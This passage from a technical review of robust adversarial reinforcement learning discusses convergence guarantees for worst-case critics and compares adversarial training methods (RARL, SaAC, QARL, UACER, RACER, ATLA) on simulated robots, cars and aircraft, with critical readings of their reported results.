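where P̂ gives the transition probabilities in the training data. The two steps together then contract the weighted average error by a factor of β. The final error is at most 1/(1 − β) times the error of the best fit to the true worst-case values.

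This condition is very strict at high discount factors. At γ = 0.99, it fails if nature makes any transition more than about 1 per cent likelier than it is in the data. Raising a probability from 0.50 to 0.51 already breaks it. In the replay example, the transition from state 1 to state 2 is ten times as likely under the current adversary (probability 1) as under the earlier one (0.1). The preprint *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning* (Tamar, Xu and Mannor, 2013) exempts transitions to a terminal state. However, the iteration may still diverge if the condition fails at just one other state, even when the critic stores that state's value exactly.

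The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Tamar and colleagues tested their method on option trading, where the learner decides when to exercise an option and the adversary shifts the probability of a price rise. With γ = 0.98 and a large permitted set, this setup severely violated the condition, but they saw no convergence problems in any experiment.

Approximators that average stored values, such as non-overlapping grid cells or nearest neighbours, converge without the condition because averaging cannot increase the largest error. Grids are impractical for robots, though. Dividing each of Hopper's eleven state variables into ten intervals would produce 100 billion cells.

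### Recent guarantees for robust TD learning

*Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (Mandal, Murthy and Srikant, 2025) removes the restriction on the discount factor. The learner sees one long run under a fixed policy. Nature may change the probabilities of next states that occur under that policy's normal dynamics, as long as the χ² divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ, stays within a limit.

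The algorithm works in blocks. At the start of each block it copies the current estimates and uses the copy in every target, so the targets stay still while the critic fits them. In deep reinforcement learning, such a copy is called a target network. The algorithm also clips the estimates to ±1/(1 − γ), the largest values possible when rewards lie between −1 and 1. Leaving out constants, the expected error after T blocks is at most

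```
γ^T · (initial error)  +  (sampling error + approximation error + bias) / (1 − γ)
```

The bias comes from a safeguard in the estimate of nature's worst case and can be made small. More data reduce the sampling error, but slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, making the error ten times smaller takes about a million times as many steps. The bound also assumes that the run keeps visiting all states and actions and that the features are sufficiently distinct on the visited data.

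The approximation error is harder to control. It is small only if the critic can closely fit the result of applying the operator to any estimates it can represent. The replay example shows that being able to represent the correct answer is not enough. With the old buffer and exact fits, the block scheme's frozen targets and clipping at 100 prevent unbounded growth, but w still rises to about 71 and stays there. The estimates are then about 71 and 100, although the true values are 0. The approximation error is 100 and the bound exceeds 10,000, so the theorem is not informative here.

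Other guarantees make different assumptions. Mandal and colleagues report that Wang and Zou's method for linear critics converges to a stationary point of a projected objective, which need not give the optimal robust values. Liang and colleagues prove convergence to the optimal robust values, but only when values are stored in a table. Zhou and colleagues bound the performance of the learned policy under conditions that include contraction after projection. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) allows more general critics if their possible errors have a simple enough structure, as measured by the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension.

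*Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) derives finite-time bounds for robust TD learning. The bounds rely on the worst-case operator being a contraction, a property that a projection can destroy. *A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping* (2026) gives conditions under which ordinary TD learning with parametrised values converges when the samples are independent. The robust results all assume a fixed set of permitted disturbances. Adversarial training replaces the worst case over that set with a network that is still learning, so these theorems don't cover it directly.

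### How evaluation errors add up

Suppose the critic does settle, with every estimate within ε of the true worst-case value. Approximate worst-case policy iteration then stays close to the equilibrium. Perolat, Scherrer and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, bound the protagonist's eventual loss by

```
2γε / (1 − γ)²
```

Errors of up to ε′ in solving the one-step games add ε′/(1 − γ)² to the bound. Tamar and colleagues prove the same 2γε/(1 − γ)² bound for their problem, in which nature chooses the transitions.

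Choosing a policy from value estimates that are off by ε can lose 2γε in value at each step. Over an episode this adds up to 2γε/(1 − γ), which accounts for the first factor of 1/(1 − γ). The second comes from repeating policy iteration. Each round adds this loss to at most a fraction γ of the previous gap to the equilibrium, so the gap settles at no more than 2γε/(1 − γ)².

At γ = 0.99 the bound is 19,800ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values never exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.005. Winnicki and Srikant also object that the bound takes ε as given and doesn't account for how least-squares fitting produces the estimates. If the fit diverges, as in the replay example, no finite ε exists to put into the formula.

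No bound on the loss proportional to the evaluation error ε can hold for naive policy iteration, because it would require the loss to be 0 when evaluation is exact. In van der Wal's game, exact naive policy iteration keeps returning to a protagonist that guarantees 4 when another guarantees 8. The loss of 4 therefore recurs even at ε = 0, where the bound would be 0 however large the constant multiplying ε. Winnicki and Srikant make this objection to Lagoudakis and Parr's extension of the scheme to linear critics. A more accurate critic would follow the exact scheme more closely, including its oscillation.

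Ren and colleagues state that naive policy iteration diverges easily with neural networks. With a neural critic, "diverges" could mean either that the iteration itself oscillates or that the value estimates grow. Recording the size of the critic's estimates during training would help tell the two apart.

### Forgetting earlier opponents

A policy with only two parameters can show how a protagonist forgets earlier opponents. One adversary pushes a robot from the right and another from the left. The robot leans by w₁ when pushed from the right and by w₁ + w₂ when pushed from the left. The correct leans are −1 and 1, respectively, so w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 2 handle both adversaries.

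| Training phase | w₁ | w₂ | Lean, push from right | Lean, push from left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right-pushing adversary | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Left-pushing adversary | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right-pushing adversary | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Each phase trains the policy by gradient descent until its lean is correct for the current adversary. Learning to handle the push from the left changes the shared parameter w₁, so the policy no longer responds correctly to the push from the right. If the two adversaries keep alternating, the errors halve with each full round and the policy converges to the correct solution. It converges because it is linear and the same two adversaries keep returning. A neural network facing new adversaries is not guaranteed to converge.

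A common remedy is to train against a pool of past opponents, as fictitious play and PSRO do. Qin and colleagues note that the Go program AlphaGo also used such a pool. Because learning to beat a whole pool can take many games, they also add a sub-network to the protagonist for each new opponent and freeze the older ones. A separate selector network learns which sub-network to use in each state. They report less forgetting and better robustness in Kuhn poker, a treasure-hunting game and a small real-time strategy game. However, the model grows with every opponent, and it may stop using what the older sub-networks learned because the selector still changes during training.

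### How often estimates grow in practice

Value estimates appear to grow without bound only rarely in ordinary deep reinforcement learning. In 2018, van Hasselt and colleagues used 57 Atari games to test variants of deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. They ran 336 settings three times on each game, varying the targets, the network size and the sampling from the replay buffer, and no run produced unbounded estimates.

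Many estimates were still impossibly large. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no true value can exceed 100, but estimates passed that limit in 61 per cent of runs with standard Q-learning targets. Van Hasselt and colleagues call this failure soft divergence. Some estimates exceeded a million before falling back below 100. Agents tended to play worse in runs with unrealistic estimates. Because the growth is temporary, soft divergence counts as erratic training among the three outcomes compared here, not as divergence in the strict sense.

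The w and 2w example can recover in a similar way. When van Hasselt and colleagues gave its critic a second adjustable parameter, the estimates first rose and then converged to 0. A flexible network may therefore recover from a feedback loop that makes a one-parameter critic diverge. Larger networks did not make the Atari runs more stable, though. With standard Q-learning, soft divergence occurred in 53 per cent of runs with small networks and 67 per cent with larger ones.

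The Atari agents had no learning adversary, so the results provide little evidence of how often growth occurs when opponents change, though the sampling tests give some indication. Drawing transitions with large errors more often, which moves the data further from the current policy, raised the rate of soft divergence from 52 to 77 per cent for standard Q-learning. The rate rose from 2 to 23 per cent for double Q-learning, which uses separate networks to choose and evaluate the next action. A change of adversary also moves the data away from the current policies, so it could plausibly have a similar effect.

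### What stabilises the critic

Target networks were among the most effective measures in the Atari tests, but van Hasselt and colleagues found that freezing the targets only slows the growth in the older w and 2w example. The same is true of the replay example without clipping. If the critic fits each frozen target exactly, w grows by 41 per cent every time the algorithm copies the network. Mandal and colleagues' theorem gives conditions under which frozen targets are enough for a linear critic, but it does not cover their test with a neural network on a simulated pendulum.

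Longer returns reduce reliance on bootstrapping. A ten-step return adds up ten actual rewards before using an estimate. In the Atari tests, ten-step returns lowered the rate of soft divergence for standard Q-learning to 21 per cent, from 94 per cent with one-step returns. In the replay example, a two-step return from state 1 reaches the end of the episode and needs no estimate. But a long return from an old buffer depends on the earlier adversary's actions, so it may be wrong for the current adversary unless the algorithm corrects for them.

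Normalisation limits the size of the features that enter the critic's output. Scaling both features in the replay example to 1 makes the value estimate equal to w in both states. The expected step then multiplies w by 1 − α[(1 − p)(1 − γ) + p], which shrinks w for every p if α is small. However, this critic can no longer distinguish the two states. Larger networks have other features that can distinguish states, so they need not lose as much of this ability under normalisation.

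Regularisation pulls the weights towards 0. In the replay example, a penalty that subtracts αλw at each step stops the growth if λ is above about 0.53. But a penalty that strong also distorts correct estimates. With a fixed target of 1 and a feature of 1, the critic would settle at about 0.65 rather than 1. A weaker penalty causes less distortion but may not stop the growth.

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, approximate how one update changes the network's values across states and actions, and examine when that change shrinks the largest error. They then modify the update based on this analysis. The resulting algorithm trained stably on standard simulated-robot tasks without target networks, and its scores were close to or above the best at the time. The tasks had only one agent, so they did not test the algorithm against a changing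 opponent. *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* (2020) lists other ways to stabilize the targets, including averaging them and restricting the actions used to compute them.

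## Neural protagonists and adversaries in simulated robots and vehicles

When both players are neural networks, training can cycle, destabilise the system or inflate the critic's estimates, and these problems can occur together. Theory rarely predicts which will occur in a given simulator, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. Some experiments track whether the policies settle, and others measure how much the results vary between random seeds. A few freeze the finished protagonist and train a new adversary against it. Only this last test estimates the worst-case value W(π), and the estimate is optimistic because the new adversary may miss the most damaging policy.

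### The RARL procedure

RARL starts with two randomly initialised networks and trains them in phases:

```
repeat N times
    n times:  run episodes in which both players act
              update the protagonist's weights      # adversary frozen
    m times:  run new episodes in which both players act
              update the adversary's weights        # protagonist frozen
```

In its experiments, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* trains both players with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can move a policy. It uses N = 100 for the pendulum task and N = 500 for the others.

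The adversary applies forces of limited strength at fixed points on the robot:

| Task | Robot | Adversary's forces |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Pole balanced on a cart | Two-dimensional, on the pole |
| HalfCheetah | Two-legged runner with six joints | Six-dimensional, on the torso and both feet |
| Swimmer | Three links in a viscous fluid | Three-dimensional, on the centre |
| Hopper | One-legged robot | Two-dimensional, on the foot |
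| Walker2D | Two-legged walker | Four-dimensional, on both feet |

The adversaries learned to time their pushes. When the pole is upright and the cart is moving fast, the pendulum's adversary pushes in the direction of travel. A push the other way would do less damage because the protagonist could steady the pole by slowing down.

Pinto and colleagues used RARL to train 50 policies per task with different seeds and compared them with policies trained using TRPO without an adversary. Even in tests without disturbances, RARL's policies got higher average rewards and varied less between seeds on every task except InvertedPendulum, where the two methods performed alike. RARL's policies also performed better under most changes in mass and friction.

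The claim that RARL makes training more stable is based on this smaller variation between seeds. That doesn't show that the two policies converge, because a protagonist can cycle between policies that earn similar rewards. Pinto and colleagues also trained new adversaries against the frozen protagonists, and RARL's policies again did better than the baseline. This suggests that adversarial training raised W(π), but not that it came close to an equilibrium.

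A later comparison in *UACER* suggests the adversary has little effect on how much performance fluctuates during training. *UACER* used soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from a replay buffer and rewards random behaviour, and tested the protagonist every five iterations on robots with altered physical properties. On four tasks, the average drop in return between successive tests was 60.5, 3.4, 33.4 and 4.5 per cent without an adversary, and 56.4, 3.9, 30.2 and 6.9 per cent with RARL. These differences are small compared with the variation over five seeds.

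### A smoothed worst-case critic for a car

Of the neural experiments, the one by Ren and colleagues comes closest to testing naive policy iteration. A simulated car follows a winding path at about 20 metres per second. The protagonist steers and accelerates, while the adversary adds a random sideways velocity of up to 0.5 metres per second and learns what mean and spread to give it. One version of the critic learns the joint value of the current protagonist and adversary, and the other uses the smoothing formula that they tried on van der Wal's game.

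In the neural version, smooth adversarial actor-critic (SaAC), the algorithm draws K pairs of actions from the current policies in each state. For each pair, it adds the immediate cost to the discounted critic estimate at the next state, which gives K numbers yᵢ. The critic's target is

```
(1/ρ) · log [ (1/K) · Σ exp(ρ · yᵢ) ]
```

High costs are bad for the protagonist, so the worst case here is the maximum cost. If the four sampled costs are 1, 1, 1 and 5, their average is 2, while the formula gives 3.67 at ρ = 1 and 4.86 at ρ = 10. The result is never more than (log K)/ρ below the largest sampled cost.

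For a finite set of disturbances, the formula with exact probabilities misses the true maximum by at most |log w|/ρ, where w is the probability that the adversary gives to the most damaging disturbance. This error can recur at every step, so the error in the value can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times larger. At w = 0.1, ρ = 20 and γ = 0.99, these limits are about 0.12 and 11.5. At w = 0 there is no limit, which is why the method can fail on van der Wal's game. In the driving task, the disturbances are continuous and the critic's target is computed from only K samples, so it cannot account for a damaging disturbance that the adversary never draws.

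The returns below are negative costs, so 0 would be perfect:

| Training method | Final return | Iterations to reach −25 |
|---|---|---|
| RARL (joint-value critic) | −280.35 ± 379.64 | Not reached |
| No adversary | −20.92 ± 12.40 | 60,000 |
| SaAC, weighted by the adversary's policy | −5.18 ± 0.69 | 33,000 |
| SaAC, equal weights | −5.38 ± 0.61 | 54,000 |

Some of RARL's runs were far worse than its average. No return can be above 0, so if the ± figure is a standard deviation over five seeds, at least one run must have returned about −690 or worse. Ren and colleagues liken this erratic training to naive policy iteration on the small game, but variation between seeds doesn't show that the policies oscillated. A critic with growing estimates could also produce a few very bad runs.

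The version with equal weights learned more slowly than the other but reached nearly the same final performance. Unlike the other version, it still accounts for disturbances that the current adversary has stopped using, so it may be the safer choice when there is time for longer training.

The experiment covers a single task with few seeds (five according to the text, ten according to a figure caption). Ren and colleagues also implemented their own RARL baseline, which updates both players at every step instead of in phases and computes gradients through a known model of the car. This baseline differs from SaAC only in the critic's target, so the comparison is stronger evidence about critics than about Pinto and colleagues' procedure. Ren and colleagues did not train new adversaries against the finished protagonists. Their robustness test applied fixed disturbances of up to 0.3 metres per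 second and compared SaAC only with training without an adversary.

### Best responses that are only local

With neural policies, J is generally neither concave in the protagonist's weights nor convex in the adversary's. It can have many peaks, valleys and flat regions, and gradient training can stop at any of them without finding a best response.

Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, illustrate the problem with a game that has one parameter per player:

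```
f(θ, ω) = θ²ω² − θω        θ and ω between −2 and 2
```

The protagonist chooses θ to raise f and the adversary chooses ω to lower it. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), but both slopes are also zero wherever θω = 0.5. At θ = 1 and ω = 0.5, for example, the payoff is −0.25. The adversary's choice is a best response, but the protagonist's is the worst it could make against ω = 0.5. Switching to θ = −2 would earn 2, but the protagonist's gradient is zero, so it gives no direction to move. If the protagonist moves slightly anyway, the adversary can adjust ω to make the product 0.5 again. Exact best responses don't get stuck at these points, but they cycle, with θ jumping between −2 and 2.

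Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that very small gradient steps end at one of these false solutions if training starts with θω above 0.5. Their claim that training converges to the equilibrium from all other starts is too optimistic. Very small steps keep θ² + ω² constant, so training that starts less than 1 from the equilibrium orbits it forever, as on f(x, y) = xy. Training that starts farther away generally ends at a false solution, even if θω is initially below 0.5. A flat training curve therefore does not prove that the protagonist is robust.

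### Adding noise to the weights

To escape false solutions, Kamalaruban and colleagues add random noise to each gradient step. The protagonist's update becomes

```
θ  ←  θ + η · (slope of J in θ) + √(2ηε) · ξ
```

where ξ is drawn from a standard normal distribution and ε sets the strength of the noise. The adversary moves downhill with noise of its own. This scheme is called Langevin dynamics. Against a fixed opponent, the weights keep moving but spend more time at policies with high returns, so over a long run they act as samples from a distribution over policies. The aim is a mixed equilibrium, in which each player draws its policy at random. The full method, MixedNE-LD, takes several noisy steps per round and smooths the weights with running averages.

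The algorithm returns only one set of weights per player, though, so the deployed protagonist doesn't randomise over policies as the mixed equilibrium requires. The supporting theorem shows only that two noisy steps from a false solution in the example lower θω on average, not that training reaches the equilibrium. From θ = 1 and ω = 0.5 with η = 0.01 and ε = 1, the expected reduction is about 0.000006.

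In the main experiments, the adversary controls part of the protagonist's action. If the protagonist chooses a and the adversary chooses b, the robot executes 0.9a + 0.1b. Kamalaruban and colleagues trained on eight simulated-robot tasks with five seeds and 500,000 time steps per run, then tested robots with between half and twice the normal mass. They report higher returns with MixedNE-LD than with ordinary gradient steps or an extragradient method. But they chose the best of 24 exploration settings for MixedNE-LD on each task and the best of only six for each baseline.

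Those mass tests measure how well a policy transfers to other robots, not its worst-case return. Training with noise but no adversary matched or outperformed adversarial training with ordinary gradients. The noise itself may therefore explain much of the benefit, whether or not it brings the players closer to an equilibrium.

### Several adversaries at once

Ren and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Vinitsky and colleagues that trains the protagonist against a population of adversaries with different random starting weights. They report that it produced more robust policies than training against a single adversary. PSRO also uses many opponents, but it stores policies from earlier rounds, while the adversaries in this method are all still learning.

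The 3×3 game shows when a population of adversaries can help. Suppose one adversary plays X, another plays Y, and the protagonist faces each half the time. A and B then earn 0 on average and C earns 1, so the protagonist picks C. Both adversaries respond with Z, and training reaches the equilibrium (C, Z).

But if the protagonist starts with A and the adversaries move first, both adversaries choose Y. The protagonist switches to B, both adversaries switch to X, and the old cycle continues with two identical opponents. A population only helps while its members differ. Neural adversaries may stay different because they get stuck at different local best responses, but their shared objective doesn't ensure that they will. The method also has to train every member of the population.

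### Starting with a weak adversary

Quantal Adversarial RL (QARL), which Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, introduced, starts with an adversary that acts almost at random and gradually makes it more effective. The training objective rewards each player for some randomness. If Q(s, b) is the protagonist's expected return after disturbance b in state s, the adversary chooses b with probability proportional to

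```
exp( −Q(s, b) / α )
```

The temperature α controls how random the adversary is. Suppose it can choose between two disturbances, one of which lowers the protagonist's return by 1 more than the other. It picks the more damaging one 52 per cent of the time at α = 10, 73 per cent at α = 1 and more than 99.99 per cent at α = 0.1. When both players respond to each other in this way, a pair of policies that no longer changes is called a quantal response equilibrium.

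Randomizing responses can stop the cycling. In matching pennies, if both players respond with temperature α, each round multiplies a small distance from the equilibrium by 1/α². The distance shrinks to a quarter of its size each round at α = 2, but at α = 0.5 it grows fourfold per round at first, and the players end up in a cycle. Lowering the temperature therefore brings the cycling back, and QARL's target temperature is close to 0.

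QARL changes the temperature α automatically by drawing it from a probability distribution and moving that distribution towards 0 after each iteration. Each move must be small and must keep the protagonist's average return above a chosen threshold. Both policies take α as an input, so each network can learn to act at many temperatures. Reddi and colleagues report that QARL performed better and was more robust than RARL on several simulated navigation and locomotion tasks.

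### Combining five critics

*UACER* (2025) attributes much of RARL's instability to noisy value estimates. SAC normally trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overvaluing actions. UACER gives each player five critics and uses

```
average of the five estimates  +  β · (their standard deviation)
```

The coefficient β falls from 1 to about 0.19 during training. Adding the standard deviation raises the estimates for actions on which the critics disagree, which encourages the player to try those actions.

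*UACER* also includes the most useful comparison of the different repairs. After training, it freezes each protagonist and trains a new adversary against it. The table gives average returns over five seeds, with MixedNE-LD adapted to SAC:

| Method | Cartpole-Swingup Sparse | Walker-Run | Hopper-Hop | Cheetah-Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 107 ± 183 | 258 ± 50 | 14 ± 16 | 268 ± 52 |
| MixedNE-LD | 0 ± 0 | 233 ± 42 | 15 ± 14 | 227 ± 54 |
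| QARL | 111 ± 189 | 254 ± 47 | 9 ± 8 | 293 ± 42 |
| UACER | 335 ± 7 | 342 ± 8 | 97 ± 17 | 313 ± 30 |

QARL did about as well as RARL, and MixedNE-LD did no better. The gains their developers reported therefore did not carry over to this test, at least when another group ran the methods. UACER scored highest on all four tasks, although its lead over QARL on Cheetah-Run is within the variation between seeds. This version of UACER builds on QARL, so the gap between them comes from the changes to the critics. A replication by another group would be more convincing, since here too the winning method's developers trained the methods they compared it with.

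When the researchers removed UACER's components one at a time, replacing the optimistic formula with the lowest estimate hurt performance most, so more accurate value estimates may not be the main reason for the gain. On the sparse cartpole task, where rewards are rare, some of the other methods earned no reward against the new adversary, so UACER may have done better there because it explored more, rather than because the two players converged more reliably.

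The theoretical claims are weaker than the experiments. *UACER* says that the method inherits a guarantee of convergence to equilibrium from RARL and its successors, but RARL has no such general guarantee, as the linear control system shows. A separate theorem assumes that each critic is correct on average, then treats the average of all five as exact. If the critics' errors were independent, each with a standard deviation of σ, the error of their average would still have a standard deviation of about 0.45σ. The critics learn from the same targets, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

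### An adversary that holds back

The same research group took a different approach in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, published in 2026. Its method, RACER, discourages the adversary from pushing a robot that is already about to fall. An adversary that keeps knocking the robot over fills the training data with failures, from which the protagonist learns little about walking. RACER therefore changes the adversary's reward from −r to

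```
−r − R(s)
```

where R(s) grows when the robot enters a dangerous state, for instance when its torso drops below a set height. The adversary then earns more by slowing the robot down than by toppling it. But the two players' rewards are no longer opposites, so convergence results for zero-sum games do not apply. The protagonist may also get less practice in recovering from pushes when it is already off balance.

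RACER also penalises disagreement between SAC's two critics. If their estimates are q₁ and q₂, and S is the average size of the estimates, the penalty is approximately

```
λ · (q₁ − q₂)² / (4S)
```

The preferred setting is λ = 0.0001. At that setting, if S is 50, the penalty as written affects a critic about two million times less than an equally large error in its ordinary training target. On Walker-Run, the average return on altered robots was 214 without the penalty, 264 at λ = 0.0001, and 205 at λ = 0.001. With five seeds and a spread of about 50, the improvement at λ = 0.0001 could be due to chance.

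Against newly trained adversaries, the full method returned 300 ± 47 on Walker-Run and 310 ± 27 on Cheetah-Run. Both averages are above those of RARL and QARL but below UACER's 342 and 313. The 2026 paper does not compare its method with UACER. It reports the same baseline figures for these tasks as *UACER* but labels the ± values standard deviations, whereas *UACER* labels them standard errors. With five seeds, a standard deviation is about 2.2 times the standard error, so the variation between runs is unclear.

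### Plain alternation on a simulated aircraft

RARL can also work well without any of these repairs. Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, trained a controller to fly a small simulated aircraft along looping paths in wind. The adversary altered six coefficients of the aerodynamic model, and flight data determined how far and how fast it could change them.

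Each iteration updates the protagonist once and then the adversary once, using 16,384 simulated steps for each. The updates use proximal policy optimization, a policy-gradient method that discourages large changes. For comparison, Marquis and colleagues trained other controllers against random changes with the same limits. They trained four policies per setting and tested each on 1,000 flights:

| Disturbance in training | Iterations | Mean path error | Maximum path error | Range of maximum error over the four policies |
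|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 4.76 m | 8.50 m | 6.92–9.99 m |
| Random | 500 | 4.94 m | 8.81 m | 7.25–10.65 m |
| Adversary | 100 | 5.83 m | 10.85 m | 9.49–13.00 m |
| Adversary | 500 | 4.21 m | 6.46 m | 5.78–6.76 m |

Adversarial training gave the worst results after 100 iterations but the best after 500, when all four of its policies had a lower maximum error than any policy trained on random changes. Stopping at 100 iterations would have led to the opposite conclusion about RARL.

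Marquis and colleagues suspect that the 100-iteration runs had not converged, but results at 100 and 500 iterations cannot show whether the 500-iteration runs had. In a separate test, one policy trained for 1,000 iterations had a mean error of 2.77 metres, lower than that of the 500-iteration policies, but its average maximum error was higher, at 8.02 metres.

The test adversary was trained against a conventional controller rather than the learned policies. The comparison was fair because every policy faced the same adversary, but that adversary had not been trained to exploit each policy's specific weaknesses. The results therefore show good performance under difficult disturbances and little variation over four runs, but they do not estimate W(π).

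Two features of the task may have helped. The protagonist only adjusts a reference control signal that already suits each part of the path, and the adversary can change the aerodynamics only gradually and within fixed limits, whereas the adversary in the linear control system could push harder without limit as the state grew. Marquis and colleagues did not test these features separately, and they caution that other formulations could produce different results.

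## Adversaries that corrupt the agent's observations

RARL's adversary pushes the robot, but other adversaries falsify its sensor readings instead. If Hopper leans left but its sensors report that it is upright, the agent chooses a torque for an upright robot, and the simulator applies that torque to the leaning one.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem a state-adversarial Markov decision process. When the true state is s, the adversary picks an observation o from a permitted set B(s). The protagonist sees only o and draws its action from π(a | o), but the reward and the next state depend on s. For robots, B(s) usually contains every reading within a small distance ε of the true one.

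If the protagonist's policy is fixed and memoryless, the adversary still faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which its actions are the observations it can show the protagonist. Value iteration therefore still finds W(π).

The protagonist's problem is harder. Against a fixed adversary, the protagonist faces a partially observed process, because the same observation can come from several true states. Policy improvement can no longer treat each state separately, because the action chosen for an observation applies in every state that the adversary can disguise as that observation. A change that improves the outcome in one state can therefore worsen it in another.

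### A game with no best memoryless policy

Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove that there is not always a memoryless policy with the highest worst-case value in every state, even if the protagonist can randomise. Their example has three states in a ring and two actions, stay and move. The protagonist gets a reward of 1 for moving out of state 1 or for staying in state 2 or state 3, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary can show the protagonist any state in place of the true one.

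Without an adversary, the best policy moves in state 1 and stays in the other two, which is worth 100 from any start. The table adds a calculation for a policy that moves 10 per cent of the time:

| Policy | Worst case from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move if it sees 1, otherwise stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
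| Move half the time | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move 10 per cent of the time | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

To guarantee 100 from state 2, the protagonist must stay no matter what it observes, because the adversary would show it any observation that might make it move. But then it earns nothing from state 1, where other policies guarantee more than 60. So no memoryless policy is best in all three states.

The theorem still allows a best policy for a fixed distribution of starting states. In a finite problem, such a policy exists because the average worst-case value changes continuously with the action probabilities. Robot training usually maximises this kind of average, so its goal is still meaningful. However, the theorem removes the state-by-state ordering of policies that the monotone improvement argument relies on.

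Alternating best response cycles in this game:

```
protagonist                       adversary's best response
sees 1: move    sees 2: stay      shows 2 in state 1, shows 1 in states 2 and 3
sees 1: stay    sees 2: move      shows 1 in state 1, shows 2 in states 2 and 3
```

Each new protagonist learns the current disguise and earns 100, and the next adversary then changes the disguise and reduces the value to 0. The best response to the second adversary is the first protagonist, so the cycle repeats. The worst-case value stays at 0 throughout, although moving 10 per cent of the time would guarantee at least 60.7.

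Memory can remove the problem because actions in this game have deterministic results. A protagonist that knows its starting state and remembers its actions can track the true state without using its sensors.

### Penalising sensitivity to small errors

One way to avoid alternating training is to make the protagonist act almost the same way on nearby observations. In the same 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues show that the adversary can lower the value in any state by at most

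```
2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · (largest absolute reward) · D
```

where D is the largest total variation distance between the protagonist's action probabilities for a true state and for a permitted false reading of it. At γ = 0.99 with rewards between 0 and 1, the factor in front of D is about 19,800, as large as in the bound for critic errors. The bound is too loose to certify most policies, but it motivates a training penalty on D.

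The penalty worked much better than adding attacks to the training data. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), an ordinary Hopper policy returned 3,168 without an attack and 733 under the strongest of five attacks. Including an attack based on the critic in every training step reduced these returns to 6 and 4, while one version of the penalty raised them to 3,704 and 1,224.

### ATLA

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) replace the critic-based attack with an adversary trained by reinforcement learning. They call the method alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). The adversary's network takes the true state as input and outputs a change to each reading, which the program clips to the permitted range.

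ATLA uses the same loop as RARL and trains both players with PPO. Its theory is about an adversary that has reached its best response, but in the experiments each player gets only one PPO update before the other's turn.

The protagonist's problem is partially observed, so ATLA can use a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries forward information from earlier observations. Memory helps, for example, in a small grid world where the protagonist has to reach a target while avoiding traps and the adversary can shift its reported position by one cell. The adversary repeatedly led the standard optimal policy into a trap, whereas a controller with eight memory states got close to the full reward. The paper gives the standard policy's return as minus infinity, which must be an undiscounted total, because with a penalty of 1 per trap and γ = 0.9 the discounted return cannot fall below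 −10.

The main tests used Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents per setting and reported the one with median robustness. They attacked it in six ways, including with 100 to 200 newly trained adversaries, and kept the lowest average return:

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
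| PPO with LSTM | 784 | 1,259 | −886 | −513 |
| PPO with sensitivity penalty | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 | 2,511 |
| ATLA without memory | 976 | 2,213 | 2,170 | 33 |
| ATLA with LSTM | 1,224 | 3,219 | 2,485 | 716 |
| ATLA with LSTM and penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 | 3,765 |

This is a much more thorough estimate of W(π) than most robot studies provide. Adversarial training helped on every task, and adding memory helped further. The paper states that ATLA without memory beats the penalty alone on Hopper and Walker2d, but in its figures the penalty alone does better on all four tasks. On Ant, most of the final robustness depends on the penalty.

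ATLA needed more tuning than PPO. The researchers searched over the adversary's learning rates and its bonus for random behaviour, and sometimes raised the protagonist's bonus too. In the chosen LSTM settings without the penalty, the adversary's policy learning rate was ten times the protagonist's on Hopper but 0.3 times the protagonist's on Walker2d. Timescale separation would call for a faster adversary on both. ATLA trained for 5 million steps on three of the tasks, where PPO trained for 2 million, and both methods trained for 10 million on Ant.

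Zhang and colleagues say that training "does reliably converge" in all their environments. As evidence of progress during training, they tested five checkpoints per task under one strong attack. The Hopper scores were 716, 631, 1,089, 3,181 and 2,244, and the Walker2d scores were 882, 1,744, 739, 2,550 and 3,239. Robustness rose overall, but the Hopper score fell by almost a third in the last fifth of training, so these checkpoints don't show that the policies had settled.

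### One evaluation for both players

Training the adversary takes its own simulated episodes. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* removes them with a method called virtual alternative training (VALT). It relies on the fact that a false reading affects the world only through the action it triggers. If Q(s, a) is the protagonist's expected return after action a in true state s, with the worst-case adversary acting from the next step on, the adversary's value for showing o is

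```
Q_adv(s, o)  =  − Σ π(a | o) · Q(s, a)          (sum over actions a)
```

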